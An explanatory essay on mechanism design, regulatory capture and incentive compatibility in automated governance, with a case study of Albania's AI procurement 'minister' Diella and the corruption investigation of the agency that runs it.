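# Incentive compatibility and resistance to capture in automated governance

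## Self-interest, capture and incentive compatibility

In automated governance, a machine executes the rules by which collective decisions are made. The rule may be a short fixed algorithm or a language model with billions of parameters, and the machine may make the decision itself or only prepare it for an official to sign. For example, a school district runs a program that assigns children to schools using their families' ranked lists. A blockchain program pays money out of a common fund once enough token holders have voted for the payment. A ministry uses a language model to score bids for a public contract.

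In all three cases somebody would gain from a different decision. Families want the better school, token holders want the grant, bidders want the contract, and people in their position have always tried to influence whoever decides. Automating the decision might end these efforts, or it might redirect them towards the people who design the machine, run it and supply its data. The machine might also have interests of its own.

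Political economists have studied how small groups gain control of public decisions. Mechanism design, a branch of economics, studies rules under which self-interested people have no reason to lie. Nisan's *Introduction to Mechanism Design (for Computer Scientists)* describes the field as economics with an engineer's perspective, similar in spirit to the design of algorithms and protocols.

### Capture

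Capture means that a decision system serves a narrow group at the expense of the people it exists to serve. The idea owes most to the economist George Stigler, in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), who attacked the view that governments regulate industries in order to protect the public. As a rule, he wrote, regulation is "acquired by the industry", which then has it run for its own benefit. (He never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article, as Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, point out, though it has stuck to him ever since.)

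A democracy may tolerate a rule that benefits a few at the expense of many because each beneficiary has much more at stake than each person who pays for it. Suppose a rule costs each of a million people one dollar and divides the money equally among ten firms, so that each firm receives 100,000 dollars. A firm would profit from spending anything less than that on lobbyists to secure the rule, even if the other nine spent nothing. A citizen who fought the rule would save one dollar if the fight succeeded, barely enough to cover the postage for a letter of protest.

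Mancur Olson (2008), in *Collective action*, argued that a member who wins something for a group of ten identical members gets a tenth of the benefit, while a member of a group of a million gets a millionth. Even ten firms have a free-rider problem, since a campaign costing 300,000 dollars could be well worth the money for the ten together but a loss for any one of them alone. But ten firms can bargain with each other in a way that a million people cannot, so large groups organise only where they can offer or withhold something besides the common cause. A union can make membership a condition of the job, and a medical association can offer insurance and journals. Consumers and taxpayers have no comparable incentives, and Olson could find no major country in which most consumers belonged to an organisation that worked mainly for them. Knowledge Problem's *Concentrated Benefits and Dispersed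 Costs* notes that the phrase in its title is often taken for Olson's thesis, although his main concern was how any lobby gets its members to pay their dues.

Stigler's evidence matters for automation because much of it concerns fixed numerical rules. By the early 1930s every American state regulated the weight of trucks, which had begun to take freight from the railroads. Texas and Louisiana allowed a payload of 14,000 pounds for trucks that served only one railway station, but 7,000 pounds for trucks that served two or more and so competed with the trains. Stigler found that states set higher limits where farmers owned more trucks, where the roads were better, and where the average rail haul was longer, because trucks threatened the railroads mostly on short hauls. These three variables accounted for about half the variation in the limits for four-wheel trucks and a quarter for six-wheel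 trucks.

The American quota on imported oil also followed a schedule. The smallest refiners could import 11.4 per cent of their daily input and the largest 3.8 per cent, a difference Stigler attributed to the political influence of small firms. He estimated that the quota cost consumers at least 5 billion dollars a year, and that the industry would have been just as satisfied with half that amount in cash. He argued that refiners preferred the quota because they would have had to share a cash subsidy with every new entrant.

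Stigler claims more than his evidence supports. Better roads can carry heavier trucks, so a legislature serving the public would also set higher weight limits where roads are better. In the equation for six-wheel trucks, the road variable falls well short of statistical significance, although Stigler calls all three variables significant. He admits that his results on occupational licensing "are not robust". An anniversary essay in ProMarket lists five core weaknesses of the article and puts overclaiming first. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) reports a milder version of the thesis from the economist Sam Peltzman, who argues that even rules that do good on balance can shelter established firms. The American bank reforms of 2010 aimed to make banks safer, but their compliance costs drove many small banks out of business. Capture in this sense is a matter of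 degree and doesn't require anyone to act in bad faith. The arithmetic of the dollar and the 100,000 dollars survives the criticism, as does the observation that a group can write its advantage into a number that every official then applies honestly.

### Mechanisms and truthful reports

Mechanism design starts from a different problem, in which the designer wants the best outcome for everybody but the information needed to find it is held by people who would gain by misreporting it. Leonid Hurwicz, who shared the 2007 Nobel memorial prize in economics for founding the field, modelled institutions as systems for exchanging messages. The Nobel committee's summary, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Leonid Hurwicz, Nobel Laureate* (2007), says a mechanism is "like a machine that compiles and processes the received messages", and in automated governance it is an actual machine.

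The participants are numbered from 1 to n. Participant i has a type tᵢ, which only she knows, such as what a bridge is worth to her, how she ranks six schools, or what it would cost her firm to lay a road. She sends a report of her type, which may be true or false. The mechanism consists of an outcome rule f, which turns the full list of reports into an outcome, and a payment rule pᵢ for each participant, which turns the same list into a sum that she pays (a negative sum is a subsidy). The money value of outcome x to her is vᵢ(x, tᵢ), and she ends up with that value minus her payment. Subtracting the payment assumes that an extra dollar matters equally to her whatever the outcome and however much she has already paid. Economists call such preferences quasilinear, and lecture notes from the University of Washington list them, along with indifference to risk, as the two standard assumptions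 of the field.

A mechanism is incentive-compatible if telling the truth serves each participant best, given stated assumptions about the others. In symbols:

vᵢ(f(tᵢ, r₋ᵢ), tᵢ) − pᵢ(tᵢ, r₋ᵢ) ≥ vᵢ(f(sᵢ, r₋ᵢ), tᵢ) − pᵢ(sᵢ, r₋ᵢ)

Here r₋ᵢ denotes the reports of everyone except i, and sᵢ is any false report that i might send. The left side is i's payoff from reporting truthfully, and the right side is her payoff from lying. Her true type tᵢ appears in vᵢ on both sides because a lie changes the outcome and the payment but not her preferences.

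A mechanism is strategy-proof if the inequality holds for every participant, every true type, every lie and every possible set of reports from the others. Participants then don't need to guess what the others will report. Bayesian incentive compatibility is a weaker condition. It replaces r₋ᵢ with the others' true types and averages both sides of the inequality over i's beliefs about those types, so truthful reporting only has to be best on average when everyone else is truthful.

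In a second-price auction, which William Vickrey analysed in 1961, bidders submit sealed bids, and the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Suppose the item is worth 100 to you. If the best rival bid is 80, any bid above 80 wins at a price of 80, so you can't do better than bidding 100. If the best rival bid is 120, you could win only by paying 120 for something worth 100. Your bid determines whether you win but not the price you pay if you do, so you can't gain by bidding anything other than your true value, whatever the others bid.

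Suppose two bidders have values that are equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 100, and the higher report wins at a price of half that report. If her rival reports truthfully, a bidder with value v who reports s wins with probability s/100 and then gains v − s/2. Her expected gain is s(v − s/2)/100, which is greatest at s = v, so reporting truthfully is best on average. This can change if she learns something about her rival's report. If her value is 80 and she knows the other report is 30, she can report 31 and pay 15.50 instead of 40. Bayesian guarantees depend on what participants believe about each other, so a leak or a well-informed insider can break them.

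The revelation principle shows that any outcome a mechanism can reach in equilibrium can also be reached by one that asks people for the truth and gives them no reason to lie. *Mechanism design*, a set of lecture slides from Duke University, illustrates this with a rule proposed by a character called Bob. Two agents play rock-paper-scissors, and the first of them picks the outcome if she wins. Otherwise, three agents vote, and everybody pays 100 dollars if there is a tie. Bob claims that the equilibria of his rule are better than anything a truthful mechanism could deliver, but a short proof shows that he is wrong.

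In an equilibrium of any mechanism M, participant i of type tᵢ plays some strategy σᵢ(tᵢ). A new mechanism can collect reports of types, play the corresponding equilibrium strategies in M on everyone's behalf, and return the outcome that M produces. If participant i could gain in the new mechanism by reporting sᵢ instead of tᵢ, she could also have gained in M by playing σᵢ(sᵢ) instead of σᵢ(tᵢ), so σᵢ(tᵢ) would not have been her equilibrium strategy. Truthful reporting is therefore an equilibrium of the new mechanism, with the same outcome as before. The argument holds for both strategy-proofness and Bayesian incentive compatibility.

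The proof constructs a new mechanism that carries out participants' strategies for them, using the private information they report. It does not rule out other equilibria of this mechanism in which participants lie. Participants must also trust that the mechanism will use their information only as promised, which requires considerable trust when somebody owns it.

### Three residents and a footbridge

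The best-known family of strategy-proof mechanisms bears the names of Vickrey, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves (VCG for short). The outcome rule picks whatever maximises the total of the reported values. Each participant then pays for the harm that her presence does to the rest:

pᵢ = (the best total the others could have had without i) − (the total the others get with i)

Ana, Ben and Carla have to decide whether to build a footbridge that costs 90 dollars, which they would split equally at 30 each. The bridge is worth 60 to Ana, 25 to Ben and 20 to Carla, so their net values after paying their shares are +30, −5 and −10. Honest residents report these net values. The total is +15, so under the rule the bridge is built. Without Ana, the total would be −15 and the bridge would not be built. Her participation leaves the other two 15 dollars worse off, so she pays a tax of 15 on top of her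 share. Leaving out either Ben or Carla would not change the decision, so they pay no tax. Here is how each resident fares by telling the truth and by lying when the other two are truthful.

| Report | Total | Bridge? | Tax on this resident | Final gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, true: +30 | +15 | yes | 15 | +15 |
| Ana overstates: +60 | +45 | yes | 15 | +15 |
| Ana understates: +10 | −5 | no | 0 | 0 |
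| Ben, true: −5 | +15 | yes | 0 | −5 |
| Ben overstates his loss: −25 | −5 | no | 20 | −20 |
| Carla, true: −10 | +15 | yes | 0 | −10 |
| Carla overstates her loss: −30 | −5 | no | 25 | −25 |

Ben doesn't think the bridge is worth its price, and he can block it. If the rule simply added up the reports and charged no tax, he would report −25 and avoid a 5-dollar loss. Under VCG, the same false report would deprive Ana and Carla of a combined gain of 20 dollars, and he would have to pay that amount as a tax.

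Whatever the numbers, a participant's net benefit after the payment is her own value plus the others' reported values at the chosen outcome, minus a term that her report cannot affect. She therefore wants the outcome with the highest total of her true value and the others' reported values, and the rule selects that outcome if she reports truthfully. The second-price auction is the same mechanism with a single item for sale. The winner pays the runner-up's bid, which measures the harm of depriving the runner-up of the item.

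Under VCG, Ben and Carla end up worse off than if nobody had proposed a bridge, and they get no compensation. Ana's 15 dollars have to leave the group, because a refund that depended on the reports would give people a reason to lie again. The rule also measures benefit by willingness to pay, so a rich resident's mild preference can outweigh a poor one's urgent need.

### What voting rules cannot do

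Many collective decisions, such as assigning school places or filling seats in parliament, allow no payments, and participants can only rank the alternatives. The central result for these decisions is negative. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved it independently in papers published in 1973 and 1975.

Suppose a finite number of voters choose among at least three alternatives, and each voter may hold any strict ranking of them. Suppose also that the voting rule picks exactly one winner for every combination of reported rankings, without using chance, and that each alternative wins for at least one combination. If the rule is strategy-proof, it is a dictatorship, meaning that there is one voter whose top choice always wins, whatever the others report.

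The theorem depends on every one of its conditions. With only two alternatives, a majority vote is strategy-proof and nobody is a dictator. With three, a voter whose favourite cannot win has a reason to vote for the more acceptable of the other two, and the theorem implies that no better way of counting will remove every such incentive. It guarantees only that, for some combination of preferences, a voter would gain by misreporting their own. It does not show that manipulation will be common or easy.

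Ways round the theorem work by giving up one of its conditions. The University of Edinburgh's lecture slides *Single-Parameter Domains* (2026) arrange the field this way, with Gibbard and Satterthwaite's result applying to the unrestricted domain and other results applying as the domain narrows.

Payments are one way to make a rule strategy-proof, because they let it charge a participant for her influence, as VCG does. But Kevin Roberts proved in 1979 that, even with payments, when there are three or more outcomes and no restriction on values, the only strategy-proof rules are those that maximise a weighted sum of the participants' values, perhaps with a fixed bonus for some outcomes. The designer can choose the weights, so a rule could count one participant's dollars double and still be strategy-proof.

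Another way to make a rule strategy-proof is to restrict the preferences people can have. If the alternatives lie along a line and each voter likes them less the further they are from her favourite point, then choosing the median of the voters' favourite points is strategy-proof. When each person's private information is a single number, such as the value of winning, a rule is strategy-proof if a higher bid never turns a winner into a loser and each winner pays the lowest bid that would still have won.

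Randomisation also avoids the theorem's result. A voting rule can draw one voter at random, with an equal chance for everyone, and adopt her first choice. Nobody gains by misreporting, because a ballot counts only if the voter who cast it is drawn. The drawback is that a town of 50,000 may end up with a project that only one resident wants.

### Four parties who can bend the rule

These results all implicitly assume that the designer wants the outcome that is best for the participants, that the operator follows the rule as written, and that each participant acts alone and has exactly one identity. The footbridge example shows what happens when any of these assumptions fails.

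Suppose the designer has a friend in the building trade and enters the cost as 90 when an honest contractor would charge 60. The residents still have every reason to report truthfully, and the friend keeps the difference. Similarly, a rule that awards every public contract to one named firm is strategy-proof, because no report can change the outcome. Incentive compatibility keeps people from gaining by misreporting, but it doesn't ensure that the rule itself is a good one.

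The operator sees the sealed reports and collects the tax. If he changes Ben's report from −5 to −15, the total falls to +5, which is still enough for the residents to get their bridge, but Ana's tax rises from 15 to 25. She cannot tell the forged bill from the true one. VCG with sealed reports is therefore not what economists call credible, which means that the operator cannot gain by a deviation that no participant could detect.

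Collusion, the coordination of several participants (or of participants and the operator) at the expense of the rest, defeats the tax altogether. Suppose Ben and Carla agree to report −50 each. The total is then −70 and the bridge is not built. Without Ben's report the total would be −20 and the bridge would still not be built, so he does not change the outcome and pays nothing. The same is true of Carla, and both therefore escape the ruinous tax that either would have paid for lying alone. Carla can do this without Ben if she can register under a second name and submit both reports herself. Computer scientists call one person posing as many participants a Sybil attack, and it is a constant danger wherever an account is easier to get than proof of identity.

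Self-interest can most obviously enter automated governance through the designer, who chooses the objective and the rules; the operator, who can see or alter the inputs, the code or the output; and the participants. It can also enter through the system itself. Nobody used to list assumptions about the system's own interests, because a formula that adds up three numbers has no interests. A system trained to maximise an objective is more worrying, since training may leave it with tendencies that nobody chose.

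Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Incentive Compatibility for AI Alignment in Sociotechnical Systems*, start from this possibility. They model AI systems as self-interested agents, each pursuing whatever objective its training gave it, and propose to govern them as economists would govern people, by choosing rules under which self-interest leads to the result that humans want. For example, if two greedy agents divide a cake and the one who cuts must choose second, that agent will cut equal halves out of self-interest. This is a position paper, and the selfishness of the agents is an assumption, not a finding. It also treats the AI system as a participant under rules written by humans. The problem is harder when the system both participates and sets the rules.

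### Who guards the guardians

Hurwicz himself did not think a good mechanism was enough. In his Nobel lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, Hurwicz (2007) took up the Roman satirist Juvenal's question about the guards a husband sets to watch his wife. Those guards can be corrupted too, so they need guards, who need guards in turn.

Hurwicz rejected the answer economists sometimes give, that an equilibrium enforces itself because, by definition, nobody can gain by departing from it alone. The definition compares only legal strategies, the moves that the rules allow. People also have illegal strategies, such as forging a report or bribing the clerk, and Hurwicz called the game they actually play, which includes both kinds, the true game. Enforcement succeeds when illegal strategies are less attractive than legal ones in the true game. Someone has to make them less attractive and ensure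 that the outcome the rules prescribe actually occurs. A mechanism is therefore always part of a larger game. *Fundamental theory of institutions* (Myerson, 2009), a lecture in Hurwicz's honour, develops this idea further.

But he did not accept that the regress must go on forever. Some people, whom he called intervenors, are honest and have the standing to keep others in line. Where officials are elected, voters can act as the top level of guardians by voting them out. Guards can also watch each other in a circle, with the second watching the first, the third watching the second, and the first watching the third. Ambition may also motivate officials to stop corruption. In one of his examples, members of an agency took bribes and passed a percentage up to their supervisors, who did the same with theirs, until higher judicial officials set up a sting, partly to advance their own careers.

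Hurwicz also mentioned devices that need no human guardian, such as car park spikes that slash the tyres of anyone who leaves by the wrong exit. He thought this was perhaps the least important case, but automated governance would generalise it.

### Two expectations

One expectation is that automation will prevent bribery by removing officials' discretion. An official can sell a decision only if she can change it. Where a program computes the winner from the bids, neither the clerk nor the supervisor who used to take a percentage has anything to sell. This remedy is stronger than the usual ones because it requires neither honest people nor a good chance of catching dishonest ones. In Hurwicz's terms, automation removes the illegal strategy from the true game instead of making it unattractive. Corruption at higher levels also becomes harder. A minister who wants to favour a friend can no longer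 discard a rival's file. He has to write the favour into a rule that applies to everybody, before he knows who will bid, in code that an auditor can rerun on the same inputs. He could still do this, but he would leave a record, and his friend might still lose.

Public choice theory, the branch of economics that treats politicians and officials as no less self-interested than anyone else, gives reason to expect the opposite, that firms will try to influence whoever sets and runs the rule. A favourable decision is worth as much to the ten firms after automation as before, so they will offer as much for it to whoever now controls the result. Stigler's truck limits are the precedent. A limit of 7,000 pounds left a weighing officer no discretion worth buying, so the railroads had no need to bribe him, and a machine would have enforced the limit more faithfully than he did.

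Automation may even increase the gains from capture. Skewing ten thousand decisions made by a thousand clerks takes many bribes, any of which may go wrong, whereas changing a single parameter in a program can skew them all. Resistance also becomes harder. Stigler argued that it isn't worth the effort for people to learn about a policy that harms each of them only slightly, and a citizen who stands to lose a dollar will be even less inclined to investigate if the harm comes from a scoring formula or the weights of a trained model.

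The two expectations could both be right, since petty bribery could fall while capture of the rule grew. They disagree mainly about how hard it is to bend a rule compared with a single case. If any change to the rule is public and the people who lose from it can read it, the first expectation is more plausible. If a few people can alter the rule quietly, automation may do no more than reduce bribes to clerks.

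## Albania's AI procurement minister

Albania's government has relied heavily on the idea that officials cannot sell public contracts if a machine awards them. In September 2025 Prime Minister Edi Rama gave an AI system, Diella, the title of minister and promised it would rid public procurement of corruption. Three months later prosecutors put the two most senior officials of the agency that built Diella under house arrest.

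### From chatbot to minister

Diella, whose name means "sun", began as a chatbot on e-Albania, Albania's portal for official documents and services. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) dates the launch to January 2025. The National Agency for Information Society (AKSHI) developed the system and still runs it with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI, according to ABC Color's *Diella, la "ministra" de IA contra la corrupción, envuelta en un escándalo* (2026). As a minister, Diella has no building, staff or budget of its own.

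Rama based his case for the promotion on Diella's lack of family ties. Arab News' *Experts question Albania’s AI-generated minister* (2025) quotes him as saying, "She has no cousins, because cousins are a big issue in Albania," and promising that tenders would be "100 percent free of corruption". He repeated the point in January 2026, saying it was not easy to be totally fair "in a country of cousins", according to Koha's *Albania created “Diella” to fight corruption*.

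Two presidential decrees, of 12 and 15 September 2025, only made Rama responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister. According to DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025), Diella is not among the 16 members of the cabinet, and the constitution reserves those posts for natural persons. On 18 September, screens in parliament showed a pre-recorded speech in which an avatar in traditional dress said it had no personal ambitions or interests. Opposition members banged on their desks, and the speaker suspended the debate after 25 minutes.

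Having a program score bids removes the family pressure that an official may face, but the program's designer and operator are still exposed to that pressure. The Albanian political scientist Lutfi Dervishi made a similar objection at the time, telling AFP that if a corrupt system supplies the data, Diella will "merely legitimize old corruption with new software".

A year after its appointment, Diella had not yet started the work it was appointed to do. Reida Kashta, head of the Public Procurement Agency, told the Balkan Investigative Reporting Network in September 2026 that the project was "still in development" and that her colleagues had only just finished drafting the technical specifications. In mid-November Rama presented a new model of centralised purchasing and said the government was ready to start building its electronic system. According to the transcript in the Media and Information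 Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, Diella will use more than 40 public registers to assemble a file on each firm, so that firms no longer have to collect certificates before bidding. It will also supervise the drafting of specifications, the calculation of price ceilings and the evaluation of bids, but people will continue to make the decisions.

Rama also announced a second system, Gjoni, to handle a range of procurement processes. Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created* reports him adding that, "contrary to what was said at the beginning", losing bidders will be able to check the process by hand. The government has been vaguer about timing. The Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike* records that the economy minister, Delina Ibrahimaj, spoke of bringing AI into tenders by the autumn of the following year, at the signing of a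 support agreement with the United Nations procurement office.

The case therefore offers no evidence yet on whether an AI system can judge bids honestly, though it does offer some about the people around the system. Koha mentions a December 2025 analysis in which experts at the German Council on Foreign Relations credited the AI ministry with making tender decisions more efficient and impartial. That is hard to reconcile with Kashta's account from nine months later.

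### The investigation of AKSHI

*AKSHI Director Arrested in Major Corruption Probe* (Tirana Times, 16 December 2025) reported an operation against eight people by SPAK, Albania's special prosecution office for corruption and organised crime. AKSHI's director general, Mirlinda Karçanaj, and her deputy, Hava Delibashi, were placed under house arrest. SPAK suspects them of belonging to a criminal group that steered the agency's tenders towards chosen companies, and regards two businessmen, Ergys Agasi and Ermal Beqiri, as the group's leaders.

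Prosecutors say that members of the group threatened the representatives of competing firms until they dropped their appeals. According to IntelliNews, citing an investigation by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project, prosecutors also suspect that somebody kidnapped a technology entrepreneur in 2025 and threatened to kill him unless he withdrew complaints against more than a dozen AKSHI tenders. The officials allegedly received kickbacks, some as cash in wine boxes. The authorities have seized assets worth about 40 million euros.

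These are still prosecutors' allegations. In January 2026 prosecutors had not formally charged the two officials. By August they had charged both of them and two owners of technology companies, but the investigation was continuing and they had not issued an indictment, which would send the case to trial.

The case has moved forward since then but has apparently not gone to trial. French police arrested Beqiri in July, and Albania requested his extradition in August, according to SkyWeb's *Mega skandali AKSHI, Shqipëria kërkon zyrtarisht ekstradimin e Ermal Beqirit* (2026). Agasi was arrested at the end of August. Karçanaj has to report to the prosecutors twice a month, as Gazeta Shqip's *Ish-drejtuesja e AKSHI-t, Mirlinda Karçanaj del pas 3 orësh nga SPAK!* reported in October. In mid-November, Albeu's *Former AKSHI director Mirlinda Karçanaj appears at SPAK over tender case* described accusations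 and reporting duties but did not mention a trial.

Diella's development was not among the suspect tenders, and ABC Color found no sign that anyone had used the platform for wrongdoing. But AKSHI operates Diella, so if the accusations are true, the people who would run a future evaluator were already selling contracts by other means.

Those other means would also have worked against an incorruptible evaluator. According to Albeu, SPAK suspects Karçanaj and Delibashi of favouring companies through unlawfully set criteria. A program that applied those criteria faithfully would have picked the same companies. A program also cannot score a bid that a firm was too frightened to submit, or reconsider a result after the losing bidder has withdrawn an appeal.

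Rama's own figures have the same limitation. In November he said that contracts awarded by direct negotiation, without a competition, had fallen from 31 per cent of all procedures in 2012 to 2.4 per cent last year, and that 23 per cent of Albanian contracts in 2025 attracted only one bid, compared with 32.3 per cent in the European Union. These figures are creditable if they are correct, but they measure only whether there was competition, so they would not detect the alleged scheme, which had competitors, published criteria and an appeals procedure. Diella also did not contribute to the fall in direct awards, because it had not yet worked on a tender.

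### Who answers for the machine

Thirty-nine MPs from the opposition Democratic Party asked the Constitutional Court to strike down the parts of the decrees that concern Diella. The court rejected the request on 8 October 2026 (Albanian Daily News, *Albania’s Constitutional Court Rejects Opposition Bid to Overturn ‘Diella’ Appointment*, 2026) and published its reasons on 9 November.

The majority held that Diella is a program that processes data in tender procedures, not a minister in any legal sense. It has no legal personality and cannot act on its own, so the rules on who may hold office do not apply to it. The judges also set out general principles, which Radio Nacional (2026) summarises. AI cannot create, extend, transfer or replace a public power. Where its results may affect people's rights, its use needs a clear legal basis and human oversight, and the institution must be able to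 suspend the system if someone may have tampered with the data. The body or official to whom the law gave the power always remains responsible, and nobody may use the technology as an excuse.

The government won partly on procedural grounds. The court found that the decrees addressed only the prime minister and laid down no general rule that it could review in the abstract. It also found that the deputies had no standing to bring a dispute over the powers of state bodies. Two judges, Marsida Xhaferllari and Asim Vokshi, thought the provisions unconstitutional and would have annulled them, according to *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026).

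The ruling prevents an official from evading responsibility by blaming the machine for an award he welcomed. It also keeps a person whom voters or judges can remove at the top of the system, as Hurwicz wanted for any system of guards. But that person may not check the machine's work. An official who has to answer for a ranking has a reason to examine it, but he also has a reason never to depart from it, because he would have to explain a departure but could approve the machine's list without explanation. If the fault lies in the criteria, he could examine the ranking carefully and still find nothing wrong.

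### An honest evaluator with a captured rule

Suppose a program scores bids with perfect honesty. A ministry wants a new computer system and receives two offers. Firm A offers a quality of 60 out of 100 for 8 million euros, and firm B offers a quality of 80 for 10 million. The price score is 100 times the lowest price divided by the firm's own bid, a common formula, which gives A 100 points and B 80. If quality has weight w and price has weight 1 − w, the totals are:

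A: 60w + 100(1 − w) = 100 − 40w

B: 80w + 80(1 − w) = 80

The firms tie at w = 0.5. A wins if quality weighs less than that, and B wins if it weighs more.

| Weight of quality | Firm A | Firm B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 88 | 80 | A |
| 0.45 | 82 | 80 | A |
| 0.5 | 80 | 80 | tie |
| 0.6 | 76 | 80 | B |
| 0.7 | 72 | 80 | B |

Whoever chooses the weight can therefore choose the winner, and a reasonable person could defend any weight in the table. An audit of the program would find nothing wrong. The designer has to set the weight before the bids arrive, but he can still favor a friend's firm if he knows that it is usually better and more expensive than its rival, which is common knowledge in a market with a handful of suppliers.

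The price formula can also be manipulated. With a quality weight of 0.45, A beats B by 82 points to 80. A third firm, C, then submits a cheap, low-quality bid that has no chance of winning.

| Firm | Quality | Price (million euros) | Total without C | Total with C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 8 | 82 | 68.25 |
| B | 80 | 10 | 80 | 69 |
| C | 20 | 6 | – | 64 |

The other bids are now scored against C's low price. The price scores of A and B drop to 75 and 60, the gap between them shrinks from 20 points to 15, and B's advantage in quality is now enough for it to win. B needs only a friendly company willing to submit a losing bid. Prosecutors in the AKSHI case accuse three businessmen of, among other things, sham participation in tenders, though the press reports do not explain what the sham bids were for.

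A designer can block this trick by measuring prices against a ceiling announced in advance instead of the lowest bid. The ceiling then becomes worth manipulating. If the price score is the percentage by which a bid undercuts the ceiling, A wins with a ceiling of 10 million and B wins with one of 20 million, even though the weight is 0.45 in both cases. Rama wants Diella to supervise price ceilings, among other things.

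It is safer to fix the weights and formulas for a whole class of contracts long before announcing a particular tender. A designer can still favour a type of firm, but can no longer tailor the rule to one contract. If a ministry varies its weights, outsiders can look for a pattern, such as quality counting for more whenever a certain company is likely to bid.

### What the theory of favouritism recommends

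Economists studied corrupt evaluators long before anyone proposed automating them. In *Auction Design and Favoritism*, Laffont and Tirole (1991) modelled a government that buys through an agency. The agency learns things about the quality of the offers that the government cannot observe, and it may distort its report to help a favoured firm. The government's best response is to reduce the agency's discretion by giving its opinion on quality less weight in choosing the winner. This sacrifices some useful information, but the information is less valuable when the agency may be corrupt.

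In *Competitive Procurement with Corruption*, Burguet and Che (2004) let firms compete in bribes as well as in offers. An official scores quality and will exaggerate the score of whichever firm pays him. The more efficient firm can afford the larger bribe, but Burguet and Che found that it sometimes loses when the official has enough power to manipulate the scores, because buying a certain victory becomes too expensive. Corruption can therefore change which firm wins, as well as move money from the firm to the official. Here too the buyer does best with a scoring rule that plays down quality relative to price.

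The two offers for the computer system show why this helps. Suppose B bribes the person who grades quality. With a quality weight of 0.45, B trails by 2 points, and each extra point of quality adds 0.45 to its total, so the grader has to exaggerate by a little under 4.5 points, which nobody would notice. With a weight of 0.4, the grader has to exaggerate by more than 10 points. With a weight of 0.2, A leads by 92 to 80, and even a perfect quality score of 100 would leave B 8 points short. The bribe is then useless, but B would also lose if its system really were perfect.

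This trade-off provides the best theoretical argument for a machine like Diella. If bidders had good reason to trust an automated grader of quality, the state could safely give quality more weight, and the public would get better roads and software as well as fewer bribes. But an operator who can secretly adjust the grader can exaggerate a bidder's quality just as Burguet and Che's official can, and in every tender at once. Neither model supports using a machine whose operator is under suspicion. Both also assume that the government wants good value. Limiting the grader's discretion would not stop a minister from setting the weights to favour a friend.

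### What electronic procurement has achieved

Governments have much longer experience with a simpler form of automation, the electronic tender, in which a website publishes the documents and often receives the bids. In *Can Electronic Procurement Improve Infrastructure Provision?*, Lewis-Faupel, Neggers and colleagues (2016) studied its effects on public works in India and Indonesia. Regions of each country had adopted it at different times, so they could compare changes in results between regions that had switched and those that had not.

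They found no evidence that the governments paid less, but quality improved. Average road quality rose in India, where independent inspectors had graded the roads, and projects in Indonesia had fewer delays. Winning bidders came more often from outside the region where the work took place, which suggests that the gain came from better contractors who had previously not heard about the work or had stayed away from the local office, rather than from any judgement by a machine. The timing of adoption across regions was not random, so other reforms may account for some of the effect.

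The study supports online tendering more than it supports an AI evaluator. It also does not address the conduct alleged at AKSHI. Albania had required electronic tendering for years before the events under investigation, and letting outside firms bid online does not prevent anyone from pressuring them in person.

The other half of Rama's reform is centralised purchasing, which has been studied in Italy. *Active and Passive Waste in Government Spending* (Bandiera, Prat and Valletti, 2009) compared what Italian public bodies paid for standardised goods, using the creation of a national purchasing agency as a policy experiment. Some bodies consistently paid more than others for equivalent items. The study attributed 83 per cent of the estimated waste to passive causes, such as incompetence or a lack of any reason to economise, and the rest to decisions that benefited the official. If the same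 were true elsewhere, much of what a well-run automatic system saved would have little to do with bribery. The share could be quite different for custom-built software, which is harder to compare than standardised goods.

In *Public Procurement in Law and Practice*, Bosio, Djankov and colleagues (2022) compared 187 countries and found that stricter procurement laws, which leave officials less discretion, went with better outcomes only where the public sector had little capacity. In more capable states, strict rules also prevent officials from using good judgement. This is a correlation between countries, but it suggests that a rigid automated system would help most where the state is weak. However, a weak state is also less able to supervise whoever runs the system.

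Brazil uses automation to check tenders instead of deciding them. Its Alice system scans newly published tender documents every day and alerts government auditors to suspicious features, and the auditors decide whether to step in. They credit it with the suspension or correction of tenders worth billions of reais. These totals are weak evidence of how much corruption Alice prevented, because the auditors might have caught some of these tenders without it and a ministry may reissue a suspended tender with only cosmetic changes. Measuring Alice's effect would require comparing the tenders it screened with similar ones it did not.

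Even so, Alice has two advantages over the plan for Diella. It examines the tender notice, where a designer would hide a favour, early enough for auditors to object before the award. Its alerts also go to auditors outside the purchasing office, whereas the Albanian decrees made the head of the government responsible for running the system that will supervise the government's own purchases.

### Bidders who aim at the score

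Even if the designer and the operator are both honest, fairness demands public criteria, and bidders will study them and change whatever earns points. Computer scientists call this problem strategic classification, after a paper of that name by Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2016). In their model, the designer publishes a rule that accepts or rejects people by their observable features. Each person then changes their features if acceptance is worth more to them than the change costs. A designer who knows these costs can allow for the changes in advance, and Hardt and colleagues showed how to compute a rule that is nearly as accurate as possible for a broad class of cost functions.

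Suppose a ministry wants only firms whose true quality is at least 70. It judges quality from documents, and a firm can add one point to its apparent quality by paying consultants 10,000 euros to polish its application. The contract would bring a profit of 200,000 euros, so a firm will buy up to 20 points. If the published threshold is 70, any firm with a true quality of 50 or more gets in. The ministry can keep out every firm below 70 by raising the threshold to 90, but a firm with a true quality of 80 then has to spend 100,000 euros on consultants to qualify, without any benefit to the public. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller et al., 2019) analyses this burden on honest applicants.

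The burden also falls unevenly. If a large company has its own department for writing applications and pays only 5,000 euros a point, it can buy 40 points and clear the threshold of 90 with a true quality of 50, while a small firm with a true quality of 69 cannot clear it. The tender then favours the companies that are best at writing applications, even though nobody has bribed anyone or altered the rule. Rama's plan to fill in the paperwork from public registers might help, since it would lower the cost of an honest application and companies would find it harder to embellish register entries than their own marketing material.

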